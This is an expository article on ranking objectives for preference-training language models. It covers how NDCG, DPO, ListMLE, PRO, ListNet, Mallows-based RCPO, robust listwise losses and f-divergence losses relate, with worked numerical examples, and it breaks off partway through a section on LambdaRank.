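# Ranking Metrics as Training Objectives for Language-Model Alignment: NDCG, ListMLE and Their Approximations

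## Ranked responses, scores and NDCG

In preference training, developers use judgements of sample answers to teach a chat model which kinds of answer to favour. This stage follows pre-training on large amounts of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Each example contains a prompt, a few candidate responses and a judgement of which responses are better. Most training methods reduce this judgement to pairs of a better and a worse response. But annotators and grading models often grade every response in a list, and these grades also show how far apart two responses are and where both stand among the rest.

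Search-engine researchers have worked with graded lists since the early 2000s, in a field called learning to rank. A search engine scores each document for a query and shows the documents in order of score. The training data are documents with relevance grades. The field's preferred measure of an ordering is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), and researchers have developed various loss functions, which are quantities that training tries to minimise, to improve it. Since 2024, several groups have applied these losses to language models.

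Language-model alignment faces the same obstacle as search. NDCG depends only on the order of the items, so a small change in the model almost always leaves it unchanged. This gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Each method in the family therefore replaces the metric with a differentiable surrogate loss. The surrogates differ in how much of the metric they preserve and in how well they train.

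### Where graded lists come from

An annotator who has read a long prompt may as well judge more than two answers to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Labelers saw four to nine responses per prompt, rated each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all, and they were encouraged to declare ties. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

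The team used those pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for quality. Shuffling all the pairs into a single pool made the reward model overfit within one pass over the data, because each response appeared in as many as K−1 comparisons. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch prevented this and took less computation, because the network had to process each response only once. The loss was still an average over pairs, even though the responses to each prompt were processed together.

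Human rankings are noisy. The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced none of that data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. At these rates, a model that perfectly reproduced one person's rankings would still differ from another person's in about one judgement in four.

Grades from a model are cheaper than grades from people. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), Cui, Yuan and colleagues collected about 64,000 prompts, drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 grade every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They put all four responses in a single grading prompt so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to each, and they required a rationale for every grade. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes its prompts for generating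 and grading responses from *UltraFeedback*.

Some evidence suggests that grading responses side by side helps. Cui and colleagues compared a reward model trained with these grades against one trained with overall grades that GPT-4 had given to each response separately. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons that neither model had trained on, the first model predicted the human choice 65.2% of the time and the second 62.0%. On three other datasets, the two were within a point of each other. The side-by-side grades were also split by aspect, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two features.

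A reward model can also grade the responses. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses per prompt from a fine-tuned model and used a reward model to estimate, for every pair, the chance that one response would beat the other. Each response's label was its average chance of winning, a number between 0 and 1. When people had supplied only a ranking, they replaced these estimates with 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 1/2 for a response against itself. The labels for a list of three are then always 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, which record the order of the responses but not how far apart the rater thought they were.

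In *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, Zhao, Wang and Yin (2025) added five responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to the four in each UltraFeedback list. They graded all nine with ArmoRM, a public reward model. To widen the spread of grades, they formed each final list of eight from the two best responses, the two worst, and four drawn at random from the other five. Although the title refers to human judgments, the labels come from a reward model, which Zhao and colleagues name among the study's limitations.

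Regardless of its source, a response list holds K answers y_1, …, y_K to one prompt x. Each answer has a label ψ_i that stays fixed throughout training, and a higher label means a better answer.

### From pairs to a score

To rank the list, the model being trained needs a number of its own for each response. The usual choice comes out of pairwise preference training, and it rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a probability model of comparisons from 1952. In this model every response has a hidden reward R(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers y_1 to y_2 depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

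P(y_1 beats y_2) = exp R(x, y_1) / (exp R(x, y_1) + exp R(x, y_2)) = σ(R(x, y_1) − R(x, y_2))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure, uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the language model π_θ to maximize the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π_θ and a reference model π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, so a large β keeps the trained model close to the reference.

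Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known fact: the objective just described has an exact solution,

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference probabilities and boosts each response according to its reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

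R(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains of the reward is the score that nearly all the ranking methods use:

s_i = β log(π_θ(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x))

With y_w for the preferred response of a pair and y_l for the other, the DPO loss is then

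L = −log σ(s_w − s_l)

The slope of the loss is −σ(s_l − s_w) with respect to s_w and σ(s_l − s_w) with respect to s_l. Each training step thus raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The size of the slope weights each pair's effect, and it is close to 1 when the model has the pair badly wrong and close to 0 when it has the pair right by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model can degenerate without this weighting. The slope never quite reaches zero, which matters for ranking because every pair still affects the scores, however slightly.

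The score is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if training has made it less probable. β is typically small (Liu and colleagues use 0.05, Zhao and colleagues mostly 0.1), so even modest scores correspond to large changes in probability. At β = 0.1, a score of 0.2 means that the response has become e², or about 7.4, times as probable as before, and a score of 0.5 means about 148 times. These ratios are less extreme than they look, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes.

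Training usually starts from the reference model, so every score is initially zero. All responses are tied, and every pair has the same DPO loss of log 2, about 0.693.

Because the scores omit Z(x), they are comparable only within one prompt. A response with score 0.5 to one question need not be better than a response with score 0.1 to another. This is not a problem for a ranking loss, which compares responses only within a list.

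### Prompts as queries, responses as documents

Liu and colleagues explicitly map preference training onto search. The prompt corresponds to the query, the candidate responses to the documents, the score s_i to the relevance score that a search engine computes, and the label ψ_i to the relevance grade that a human assessor gives a document. A language model under preference training is then a ranking model, and it can be trained with any loss function of labels and scores from the search literature. DPO is one such loss. When the list has two responses, it is the same as the pairwise logistic loss, which search researchers have used since 2005.

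Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, map alignment onto search differently. Search systems commonly use a fast retriever to fetch candidates from the whole collection and a slower reranker to order them. In their mapping, the language model is the retriever, the set of all possible responses is the collection, and the reward model is the reranker. This is closer to how a chat model works in use, when it has to find one good answer without a list to choose from. The mapping of Liu and colleagues describes training, where the list already exists and the model only has to score it. The losses are much the same under either mapping, and Jin and colleagues also arrive at DPO as the pairwise case.

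The usual reason for giving the top of a ranking the most weight is that people reading search results pay less attention as they move down the page. But nobody reads a language model's ranking of its training responses. That ranking matters only through its effect on what the model later writes.

### Gain, discount and NDCG

NDCG builds on two ideas: good items are worth more than mediocre ones, and an item is worth less the further down it appears. The gain expresses the first idea. It is the value of a response apart from its position, usually

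g_i = 2^ψ_i − 1

The discount expresses the second. It is the factor by which rank r reduces the gain:

d(r) = 1/log2(1 + r)

The discount is 1 at rank 1, then 0.631, 0.5 and 0.431 at ranks 2, 3 and 4. It falls quickly at first and slowly afterwards.

Sorting the responses by score, highest first, gives each its rank r_i. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the discounted gains, and NDCG divides the sum by the DCG of the ideal ranking, in which the labels run from highest to lowest:

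DCG = Σ_i g_i · d(r_i)  and  NDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

Dividing by the ideal DCG puts prompts with different labels on a common scale, where a perfect order scores 1. It also cancels any constant that multiplies every DCG, such as the one introduced by changing the base of the logarithm. Liu and colleagues therefore get the same NDCG with a plain logarithm in the discount as they would with base 2.

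For example, four responses A, B, C and D have the labels 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and the model currently gives them the scores 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3. Sorting by score ranks B first, although A has the highest label.

| Response | Label ψ | Gain | Score s | Rank | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.741 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.741 |
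| C | 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | 4 | 0.431 | 0 |

The last column adds up to a DCG of 1.532. In the ideal order the sum is 1 + 0.741 × 0.631 + 0.320 × 0.5 = 1.627, so NDCG is 1.532/1.627, or about 0.941.

The mistake in this example is at the top of the list. If the model had instead ordered A and B correctly and swapped C and D, NDCG would have been 0.986. The labels of C and D differ by 0.4, and those of A and B by only 0.2, but swapping C and D lowers NDCG by less than a quarter as much because the discount hardly changes between ranks 3 and 4.

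The form of the gain matters little when labels lie between 0 and 1. Over that range 2^ψ − 1 never differs from ψ by more than 0.09, and when Zhao and colleagues used ψ as the gain, their results barely changed. The form matters more with coarse integer grades. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the metric with labels 5, 4, 3 and 2, which have gains of 31, 15, 7 and 3. Their example ranks the second-best response last, yet NDCG is still 0.958 because the best response is ranked first and holds more than half of the total gain. Using raw grades on a 1-to-5 scale in the exponential gain would therefore train mostly for the top position.

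A common variant, NDCG@k, sums the discounted gains over the first k ranks and divides by the same sum for the ideal order. For the four responses above, NDCG@2 is 0.935 and NDCG@1 is 0.741, the gain of B divided by the gain of A. Zhao and colleagues first define NDCG@k slightly differently, summing over the k responses with the best labels, wherever the model has ranked them. Under that definition, NDCG@1 would be 0.631, the discount at A's actual rank. The two definitions agree when k equals the length of the list. Zhao and colleagues use the ordinary definition in their training loss.

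An average over pairs can hide ranking errors that NDCG detects. In the example, the DPO loss averaged over all six pairs is 0.562, below the 0.693 (log 2) of a model that has learned nothing, although the best response is in second place. Zhao and colleagues make the same point with a list of three, where scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 give an average loss of 0.662 and a wrong order. A loss below log 2 guarantees the right order only when there are just two responses. The problem is limited, since training does not stop at log 2 and lowering the average further tends to fix the wrong pairs as well. But NDCG, unlike the average pairwise loss, directly measures whether the list is in order. With no ties among the labels, it equals 1 only if every response is in its proper place.

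### How the spread of labels sets the range

An NDCG of 0.941 is less impressive than it sounds, because even the worst possible order of the four responses, which puts D first and A last, scores 0.616. A random order scores 0.811 on average, so a model with no knowledge of the labels would on average score about halfway along the useful range, from 0.616 to 1.

The lowest NDCG a list can receive depends on its labels. Liu and colleagues compare two lists of three responses, one labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. A loss that uses only the order of the labels treats the two lists identically, but NDCG does not. Reversing a list gives the worst possible order, which lowers NDCG from 1 to about 0.609 for the first list and 0.989 for the second. The drops are 0.391 and 0.011, so the first list can contribute about 35 times as much to a loss that averages NDCG over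 prompts.

NDCG changes little when two responses with similar grades swap places, which seems like a good property for most data. A gap of 0.01 between two grades from a reward model is probably noise, and training the language model to reproduce it would be a waste at best. Responses with equal labels can swap places without changing NDCG at all, whereas a loss built on a strict order has to impose an arbitrary order on them. The drawback is that a small but real difference, such as one wrong figure in an otherwise identical answer, barely affects NDCG unless the grader marks it down heavily.

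NDCG depends on the level of the labels as well as their spread. A list labelled 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09 has the same gaps as the narrow list above, but reversing it gives an NDCG of 0.953 because the gaps are larger in proportion to the gains. This is a problem for labels taken directly from a Bradley–Terry reward model, in which only differences between rewards have meaning. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt would change NDCG without changing any predicted preference. The labels used by Liu and colleagues avoid this problem because they are average chances of winning against the same list, so they always centre on one half, provided that the reward model's two chances for each pair add up to one.

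An average NDCG over a dataset is hard to interpret without the labels. A score of 0.98 would be excellent on lists with widely spread labels, but on lists like the narrow one, every possible ordering scores higher.

### Why NDCG has no useful gradient

To improve the model by gradient descent, one needs to know how the objective responds to a very small change in the parameters. The scores do respond: nudge a parameter, and every s_i moves a little. The trouble comes at the next step, from scores to ranks. A response's rank is one plus the number of responses with a higher score,

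r_i = 1 + (number of j with s_j > s_i)

and a count doesn't change by small amounts. It stays put until two scores cross and then jumps by one.

In the running example, suppose that A's score moves while B, C and D keep theirs at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3.

| Score of A | Order | NDCG |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.3 | B, C, D, A | 0.844 |
| between −0.3 and 0.1 | B, C, A, D | 0.887 |
| between 0.1 and 0.5 | B, A, C, D | 0.941 |
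| above 0.5 | A, B, C, D | 1 |

NDCG is a step function of A's score, with four flat steps. Raising A's score from its present value of 0.2 to 0.49 would not change NDCG, but raising it just past 0.5 would increase NDCG to 1. The slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, where two scores are equal. The same holds when all four scores change at once, because each of the 24 possible orders of the responses corresponds to its own region in the space of scores, and NDCG is constant within each region. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is a sum of terms that each contain one of these slopes as a factor, so it is also zero wherever it exists.

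DPO behaves quite differently at the same point. A trails B by 0.3, and the loss on that pair raises A's score and lowers B's with a gradient of magnitude σ(0.3), about 0.574. It continues to do so after A overtakes B. NDCG ignores the size of a lead, so leading by 0.001 counts the same as leading by 10, and multiplying every score by 100 leaves NDCG unchanged.

At the start of training every score is zero, so all four responses are tied. NDCG can jump wherever two scores are equal, and all of these jumps meet at this point. A surrogate loss has to provide a sensible direction from here. Taken literally, the rank formula puts all four responses first and gives an NDCG of 1.27, above the supposed maximum of 1, so any program that computes the metric needs a rule for breaking ties.

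A closer imitation of the staircase is also a closer imitation of its flat treads, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. The existing methods get round the missing gradient in four ways:

- **Fit the order by likelihood.** ListMLE leaves NDCG aside and maximises the probability of the labelled order under a model of rankings, which is a smooth function of the scores.
- **Weight the pairs.** LambdaRank and its language-model version, LiPO-λ, keep the pairwise logistic loss but multiply each pair's term by the amount that NDCG would change if the two responses swapped places.
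- **Smooth the ranks.** ApproxNDCG replaces the count in the formula for r_i with a sum of logistic functions, so that ranks take fractional values and shift gradually as scores approach each other.
- **Smooth the sort.** NeuralNDCG and methods based on sorting networks replace the sorting step itself with a matrix of fractions, which assigns every response partly to several positions.

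## Fitting the whole order by likelihood: ListMLE

Xia and colleagues proposed ListMLE for search in 2008. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimation. The method assumes that the labelled order came from a random process that depends on the scores, and it adjusts the scores to make that order as probable as possible.

### The probability of an order

The random process is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. A rater picks the best response in the list, removes it, picks the best of the rest, and continues until the list is empty. At each step, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores still in the list (a softmax).

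Let y_1 be the response with the highest label, y_2 the next, and so on down to y_K. The probability of the labelled order is then

P = Π_k exp(s_k) / Σ_{j≥k} exp(s_j)

and the ListMLE loss is its negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

L = Σ_k [ log Σ_{j≥k} exp(s_j) − s_k ]

In the running example, the labelled order is A, B, C, D and the scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3.

| Step | Still in the list | Correct pick | Chance of the correct pick | Loss |
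|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.259 | 1.351 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.472 | 0.751 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.599 | 0.513 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 0 |

The chances multiply to 0.073, and the losses add up to 2.615. At the start of training, when all scores are zero, each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of 1/24, and the loss is log 24, or 3.178. The model has made some progress, but it still gives a higher probability (0.083) to B, A, C, D, the order given by its own scores.

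With two responses, the second step has probability 1, so it adds nothing to the loss. The loss is then −log[exp(s_1)/(exp(s_1) + exp(s_2))] = −log σ(s_1 − s_2), which is the DPO loss.

The two approaches differ on longer lists. A list of eight contains 28 pairs, but seven choices are enough to describe its order. A loss over all pairs counts the 28 comparisons as separate pieces of evidence, although many of them follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, for example, then A must rank above C. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) describe the sum over pairs as a composite likelihood, built from parts of the data, that uses a ranking less efficiently than the joint likelihood of the whole order.

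That advantage depends on how well the Plackett–Luce model describes the rater. The model assumes that the relative chances of two responses being chosen don't depend on what else is in the list. A real rater may well violate this if the list contains three near-copies of one answer.

### The same loss with different scores

Rafailov and colleagues derived the listwise form of DPO in an appendix by putting the reward implied by the language model into the Plackett–Luce formula. The term β log Z(x) appears in every exponential, so it cancels, just as it does for pairs. The result is ListMLE with the usual score. Liu and colleagues point out that the DPO paper reports no experiments with it.

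Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, arrived at the same formula from another direction and did test it. They began with a loss that contrasts the best response with all the others, then added the contrast between the second-best and everything below it, and so on down the list. Their method is called PRO. Its score is the average log-probability per token,

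s_i = (1/|y_i|) · log π_θ(y_i|x)

where |y_i| is the number of tokens in the response.

PRO and the listwise form of DPO apply the same loss function to the scores, but Zhao and colleagues note that the scores differ. Liu and colleagues' description of the two methods as equivalent is therefore true only of the loss as a function of the scores. With the usual score, all responses start training tied at zero, whereas PRO initially ranks them by the model's average log-probability per token. Dividing by length keeps long responses from scoring low merely because they contain more tokens, but it also changes the scale. If two responses have 100 tokens each, a lead of 1 under PRO means that one is e^100 times as probable as the other. Under the usual score with β = 0.1, a lead of 1 means that training has changed the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of e^10.

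PRO also has no reference model, so nothing in the ranking loss keeps the trained model near its starting point. Song and colleagues add a supervised loss on the best response, with a weight of 0.05(K−1)². This weight rises from 0.05 for two responses to 2.45 for eight, so imitating the best response counts for more as lists get longer. A score without a reference model can also be derived from theory. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) does this with a Plackett–Luce loss whose score is a constant times log π_θ(y|x), not divided by length, and Z(x) cancels there as well.

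Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on human comparisons of two responses, and then on the same data with a third response from another model. A reward model that had not ranked the training lists graded the results on a scale up to 100.

| Training lists | DPO | PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Two responses | 52.75 | 55.35 |
| Third response from Alpaca | 59.27 | 58.72 |
| Third response from ChatGPT | 64.10 | 67.97 |

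These figures provide little evidence about listwise training. In the first row, PRO leads with lists of two, where its ranking loss is an ordinary pairwise loss, so the lead must come from the score, the supervised term or the training settings. With three responses, PRO won once and narrowly lost once. The source of the third response mattered more than the loss, since adding ChatGPT's answers raised DPO by 11 points and PRO by 13.

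### The gradient

*C2-DPO* (2025) writes the listwise loss as a sum of cross-entropies, one for each step of picking the next response from those that remain. At each step, the target is 1 for the correct pick and 0 for every other response. This form makes the gradient easy to derive, because the derivative of a softmax cross-entropy with respect to a score is the softmax probability minus the target.

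The response at true position k takes part in steps 1 to k, and it is the correct pick only at step k. Write p_m(k) for its share at step m. Adding up the slopes and reversing the sign gives the push on its score, which is the direction in which gradient descent moves it:

−∂L/∂s_k = 1 − Σ_{m≤k} p_m(k)

| Response | Share at step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.259 | – | – | – | +0.741 |
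| B | 0.350 | 0.472 | – | – | +0.179 |
| C | 0.234 | 0.316 | 0.599 | – | −0.149 |
| D | 0.157 | 0.212 | 0.401 | 1 | −0.770 |

The pushes add up to zero because raising every score by the same amount changes no probability. B's net push is upwards even though the model ranks it too high. The first step pushes B down by 0.350, but the second pushes it up by 0.528 because B should rank above C and D. The gap between A and B still narrows because A's push is four times as large.

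### Low ranks, ties and margins

A response appears in one more softmax for each place it drops in the ranking. The best response appears only in the first, so its push cannot exceed 1, while the worst appears in all K−1 steps that involve a choice, so its push can approach −(K−1). In a list of eight responses with equal scores, the push is +0.875 on the best and −1.718 on the worst. ListMLE therefore has no equivalent of NDCG's discount, and much of its gradient goes toward lowering the scores of responses at the bottom of the list.

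As a remedy for search, Lan and colleagues proposed a position-aware version of ListMLE in 2014 that multiplies the loss at each step by a weight that shrinks with position. With the NDCG discount as the weight, A's push in the running example stays at +0.741, D's shrinks from −0.770 to −0.491, and B's changes from +0.179 to −0.016. It is less obvious that the bottom of the list deserves less attention in alignment, where no user reads the ranking and teaching a model to avoid its worst answers may matter as much as teaching it to prefer the best.

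ListMLE ignores the sizes of the labels, and position weights don't restore them. To address this, Song and colleagues tried a version of PRO that also uses the grades from a reward model. At each step, they multiply the score of every lower response by the gap between its grade and that of the correct pick, and they multiply the correct pick's score by the largest of these gaps. The gradient for each lower response then includes its gap as a factor, so a response with almost the same grade as the correct pick gets hardly any push downwards at that step. They report that this helped considerably when they trained without the supervised term, and somewhat when they included it.

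Equal labels cause a related problem, because the loss favours whichever tied response the sort puts first. If A and B had equal labels and all scores were zero, the one sorted first would get a push of +0.75 and the other +0.417. The simplest fix is to shuffle tied responses each time the list comes up in training, since the loss averaged over the two orders is lowest when the tied scores are equal.

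Another option is to add up the probabilities of all orders that fit the labels. In the running example, the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D have a combined probability of 0.156, and the loss would be its negative logarithm, 1.855. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, starts from this kind of likelihood for sets of items with no order among them. It calls the direct calculation infeasible even for sets of moderate size, because the number of orders grows factorially. Five tied responses, for example, have 120 possible orders. The calculation would usually still be feasible for lists of eight responses with a few ties.

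ListMLE also keeps widening the gaps between scores after the order is right. If A and B exchanged their scores in the example, NDCG would rise to 1, but the loss would only fall from 2.615 to 2.485. Multiplying all the scores by ten would then lower the loss to 0.403 without changing the order. With one fixed order per list, no finite set of scores minimises the loss. DPO has the same property. Wide gaps can be useful because they are less likely to reverse when the model changes later in training. But they also mean larger departures from the reference model, and widening them lowers the loss even between responses that a second rater might have ranked in the opposite order.

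Zhao and colleagues trained in fp16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent numbers above 65,504, because their graphics cards did not support bfloat16, which has a wider range. Training in fp16 normally involves loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor so that small gradients don't round to zero. ListMLE produced loss-scaling errors, which they attribute to its lack of normalisation. ListMLE sums its terms, whereas their pairwise losses average them. For eight responses with equal scores, ListMLE starts at log 40,320, or 10.6, while the average pairwise loss starts at 0.693. Dividing the loss by K−1 would lower the starting value to about 1.5, and bfloat16 would remove most of the danger of overflow.

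### One softmax for the whole list

ListNet, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a close relative of ListMLE that avoids several of these problems. It applies a single softmax to the whole list and compares the result with a target distribution made from the labels. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, the target for each response is its share of the total label:

L = −Σ_i t_i log p_i,  with t_i = ψ_i / Σ_j ψ_j and p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

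They identify this with a loss that Chen and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024.

The push on each score is t_i − p_i. In the running example the targets are 0.455, 0.364, 0.182 and 0, which gives pushes of +0.196, +0.014, −0.053 and −0.157. The pushes reach zero when the shares match the targets, so the best lead for A over B is log(1/0.8), or 0.223, and training reduces any larger lead. Items with tied labels end up with tied scores, and only a label of exactly zero, like D's, still pushes a score toward minus infinity.

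ListNet also distinguishes between lists that have the same order but different gaps between labels, whereas ListMLE gives them the same loss for the same scores. For labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, ListNet's ideal score gap between the first and last responses is log 99, or 4.6, while for 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 it is 0.04. The drawback is that ListNet, like NDCG, depends on the level of the labels as well as their spread. Another common version uses the softmax of the labels as the target, which removes the dependence on level but needs a temperature to set how sharply the target favours the best response.

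*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the single-softmax loss to combine several kinds of grade. In UltraFeedback, for instance, the response graded highest for honesty may not be the one graded highest for helpfulness. Sun and colleagues make a target distribution for each aspect and train on a weighted mixture of them. They draw the weights at random during training and want users to be able to change them later without retraining.

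The objective as written does not seem to provide that control. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, and the model's probabilities in the formula don't depend on the weights. Training on random mixtures therefore has the same average gradient as training on their average. To follow a user's weights, the model would have to receive them as part of its input.

They compared their method with DPO and with SimPO, a pairwise method without a reference model, on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With Llama 3 8B, their method's average accuracy was 63.3%, against 58.4% for DPO. The corresponding figures were 46.2% and 43.7% with Llama 3.2 1B, and 61.5% and 60.5% with Qwen2 7B. Neither DPO nor SimPO uses whole lists, so the gains could come from the additional responses, the mixing of aspects or the loss. The benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so they don't measure whether people would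 prefer what the model writes.

### Partial rankings and another model of choice

A rater may be sure of the best two responses out of eight and have no opinion about the rest. The Plackett–Luce loss can handle this by stopping after the first k steps, which leaves the remaining responses unordered. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, include this shortened loss in Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), a framework that turns probability models of human choice into training losses. With k = 1, the loss contrasts the best response with all the others without ranking the others.

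Plackett–Luce also assumes a particular kind of error in the rater's choices. Economists model a rater as adding random noise to each option's value and choosing the option with the highest total. If the noise is independent for each option and follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax shares. Other distributions give other models, most of which are harder to compute.

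Tang and Feng's second example starts from orders instead of values. A Mallows model assumes that there is one central ranking and that other rankings become exponentially less likely with their distance from it. They use a distance called the reverse major index, which counts neighbouring responses in the wrong order and gives more weight to mistakes near the top. After smoothing, the loss for a full ranking is

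L = −log φ(x) · Σ_{i<K} (K − i) · σ(s_{i+1} − s_i)

where φ(x), between 0 and 1, describes how widely rankings for the prompt scatter. The more they scatter, the closer φ(x) is to 1 and the less the prompt counts. In the running example the three neighbouring pairs have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the sum is 2.927. The wrongly ordered pair A and B contributes 1.723 of it.

The Mallows loss uses the logistic function without the logarithm that DPO and ListMLE apply to it, which changes how it handles large errors. As the score gap in a misordered pair widens, the ListMLE loss grows without limit, while the Mallows loss levels off at the pair's weight and its gradient shrinks toward zero. This limits the effect of a wrong label, but it also leaves little gradient to fix a correctly labeled pair that the model has badly misordered.

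Tang and Feng tested RCPO on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They report that it consistently beat competing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a model judges the answers. They single out the Mallows version as strong on both pairs and longer rankings.

### Allowing for wrong labels

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett–Luce model and guard against errors in the recorded order. They suppose that an adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the recorded order to any other order of the same responses, and they train against the worst such move. The loss becomes

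L_robust = (1 − ρ) · L(recorded order) + ρ · L(worst order)

Sorting the scores is enough to find the worst order, so there is no need to check all 40,320 orders of a list of eight. The terms −s_k add up to the same total in any order, so only the logarithms of the sums differ. These are largest when the highest scores stay in the sums for as long as possible. The worst order therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest. In the running example, this is D, C, A, B, with a loss of 3.985. At ρ = 0.1 the robust loss is 2.752.

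The additional term always pulls the scores together, so the loss has a finite optimum. For two responses and ρ below one half, the optimal score difference s_1 − s_2 is log((1 − ρ)/ρ). At ρ = 0.1 this is 2.197, which gives the preferred response a 90% chance of ranking first, whereas plain ListMLE would keep pushing that probability towards 100%.

In experiments with fixed data, Wu and colleagues found that the robust loss largely preserved performance on clean labels and helped most when the labels contained severe errors at the top of the ranking. They also trained the model on lists of its own responses, generated during training and ranked by a reward model. In this setting, the correction made longer lists more reliable and improved results according to both the reward model and a GPT-4 judge. Their proof that training on fixed data converges to the best solution assumes that scores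 are linear in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks.

### Weighing each response on its own

Haldar and colleagues replace the softmax with a method that treats a ranking as samples from two distributions, one of preferred responses and one of rejected ones, and trains the model to tell them apart. High-ranked responses count mostly towards the preferred distribution and low-ranked ones towards the rejected distribution. Any f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can measure the distance between the two distributions, and each choice gives a different loss.

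Let b_i be the weight of the response at rank i as a preferred example and a_i its weight as a rejected one. The two versions that worked best are

Total variation: L = −½ Σ_i (b_i − a_i) · σ(s_i)
Reverse Kullback–Leibler: L = Σ_i [ b_i exp(−s_i) + a_i s_i ]

With Haldar and colleagues' weights, b_i − a_i for a list of four is 0.5, 0.25, −0.111 and −0.639. The total-variation loss thus raises the scores of the first two responses, A and B, and lowers those of the last two, whatever the other scores are. On a single list, it would raise A and B without limit. A has twice B's weight and would usually rise faster, but no term in the loss compares them. This fits the accompanying theorem, which guarantees only that a better response scores no lower than a worse one.

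Under the reverse Kullback–Leibler loss, the score of each middle response settles at log(b_i/a_i). For a list of four, that is 1.386 for the second response and −0.511 for the third. The last response has no such target because its score enters the loss only through the term a_i s_i. The loss therefore decreases without limit as the score falls, and the gradient stays constant. The theory avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of new lists, in which any response could appear at any rank. That assumption doesn't hold for a fixed dataset, so training depends on a low learning rate or early stopping to limit how far the score falls.

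For their tests, Haldar and colleagues had five models answer each UltraFeedback prompt and a reward model rank the answers. They then trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Models trained with either new loss consistently recovered the target order better and generated better answers than those trained with the listwise form of DPO or Tang and Feng's Mallows loss. The tests used only lists in which the reward model gave neighbouring responses clearly different scores. ListMLE's trouble with ties and near-ties therefore can't explain its worse results here, and the tests don't show how well the new losses would work on lists that contain them.

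## Weighting pairs by their effect on NDCG: LambdaRank and LiPO-λ

ListMLE and its relatives do not use NDCG. LambdaRank, which Microsoft researchers introduced for web search in 2006, weights each pair by its effect on NDCG, without differentiating the metric. LiPO-λ does the same for language models.

### Choosing the gradient first

In *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, Burges, Ragno and Le wanted to improve on RankNet, an earlier Microsoft ranker trained with the pairwise logistic loss. That loss approximates the number of misordered pairs, which can be the wrong thing to reduce. Suppose a search returns ten documents and only the first and last are relevant. The last is ranked below eight irrelevant documents, which makes eight pairwise errors. Moving the first document down to second place and the last up to third leaves only two errors, but the user now sees an irrelevant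 document first.

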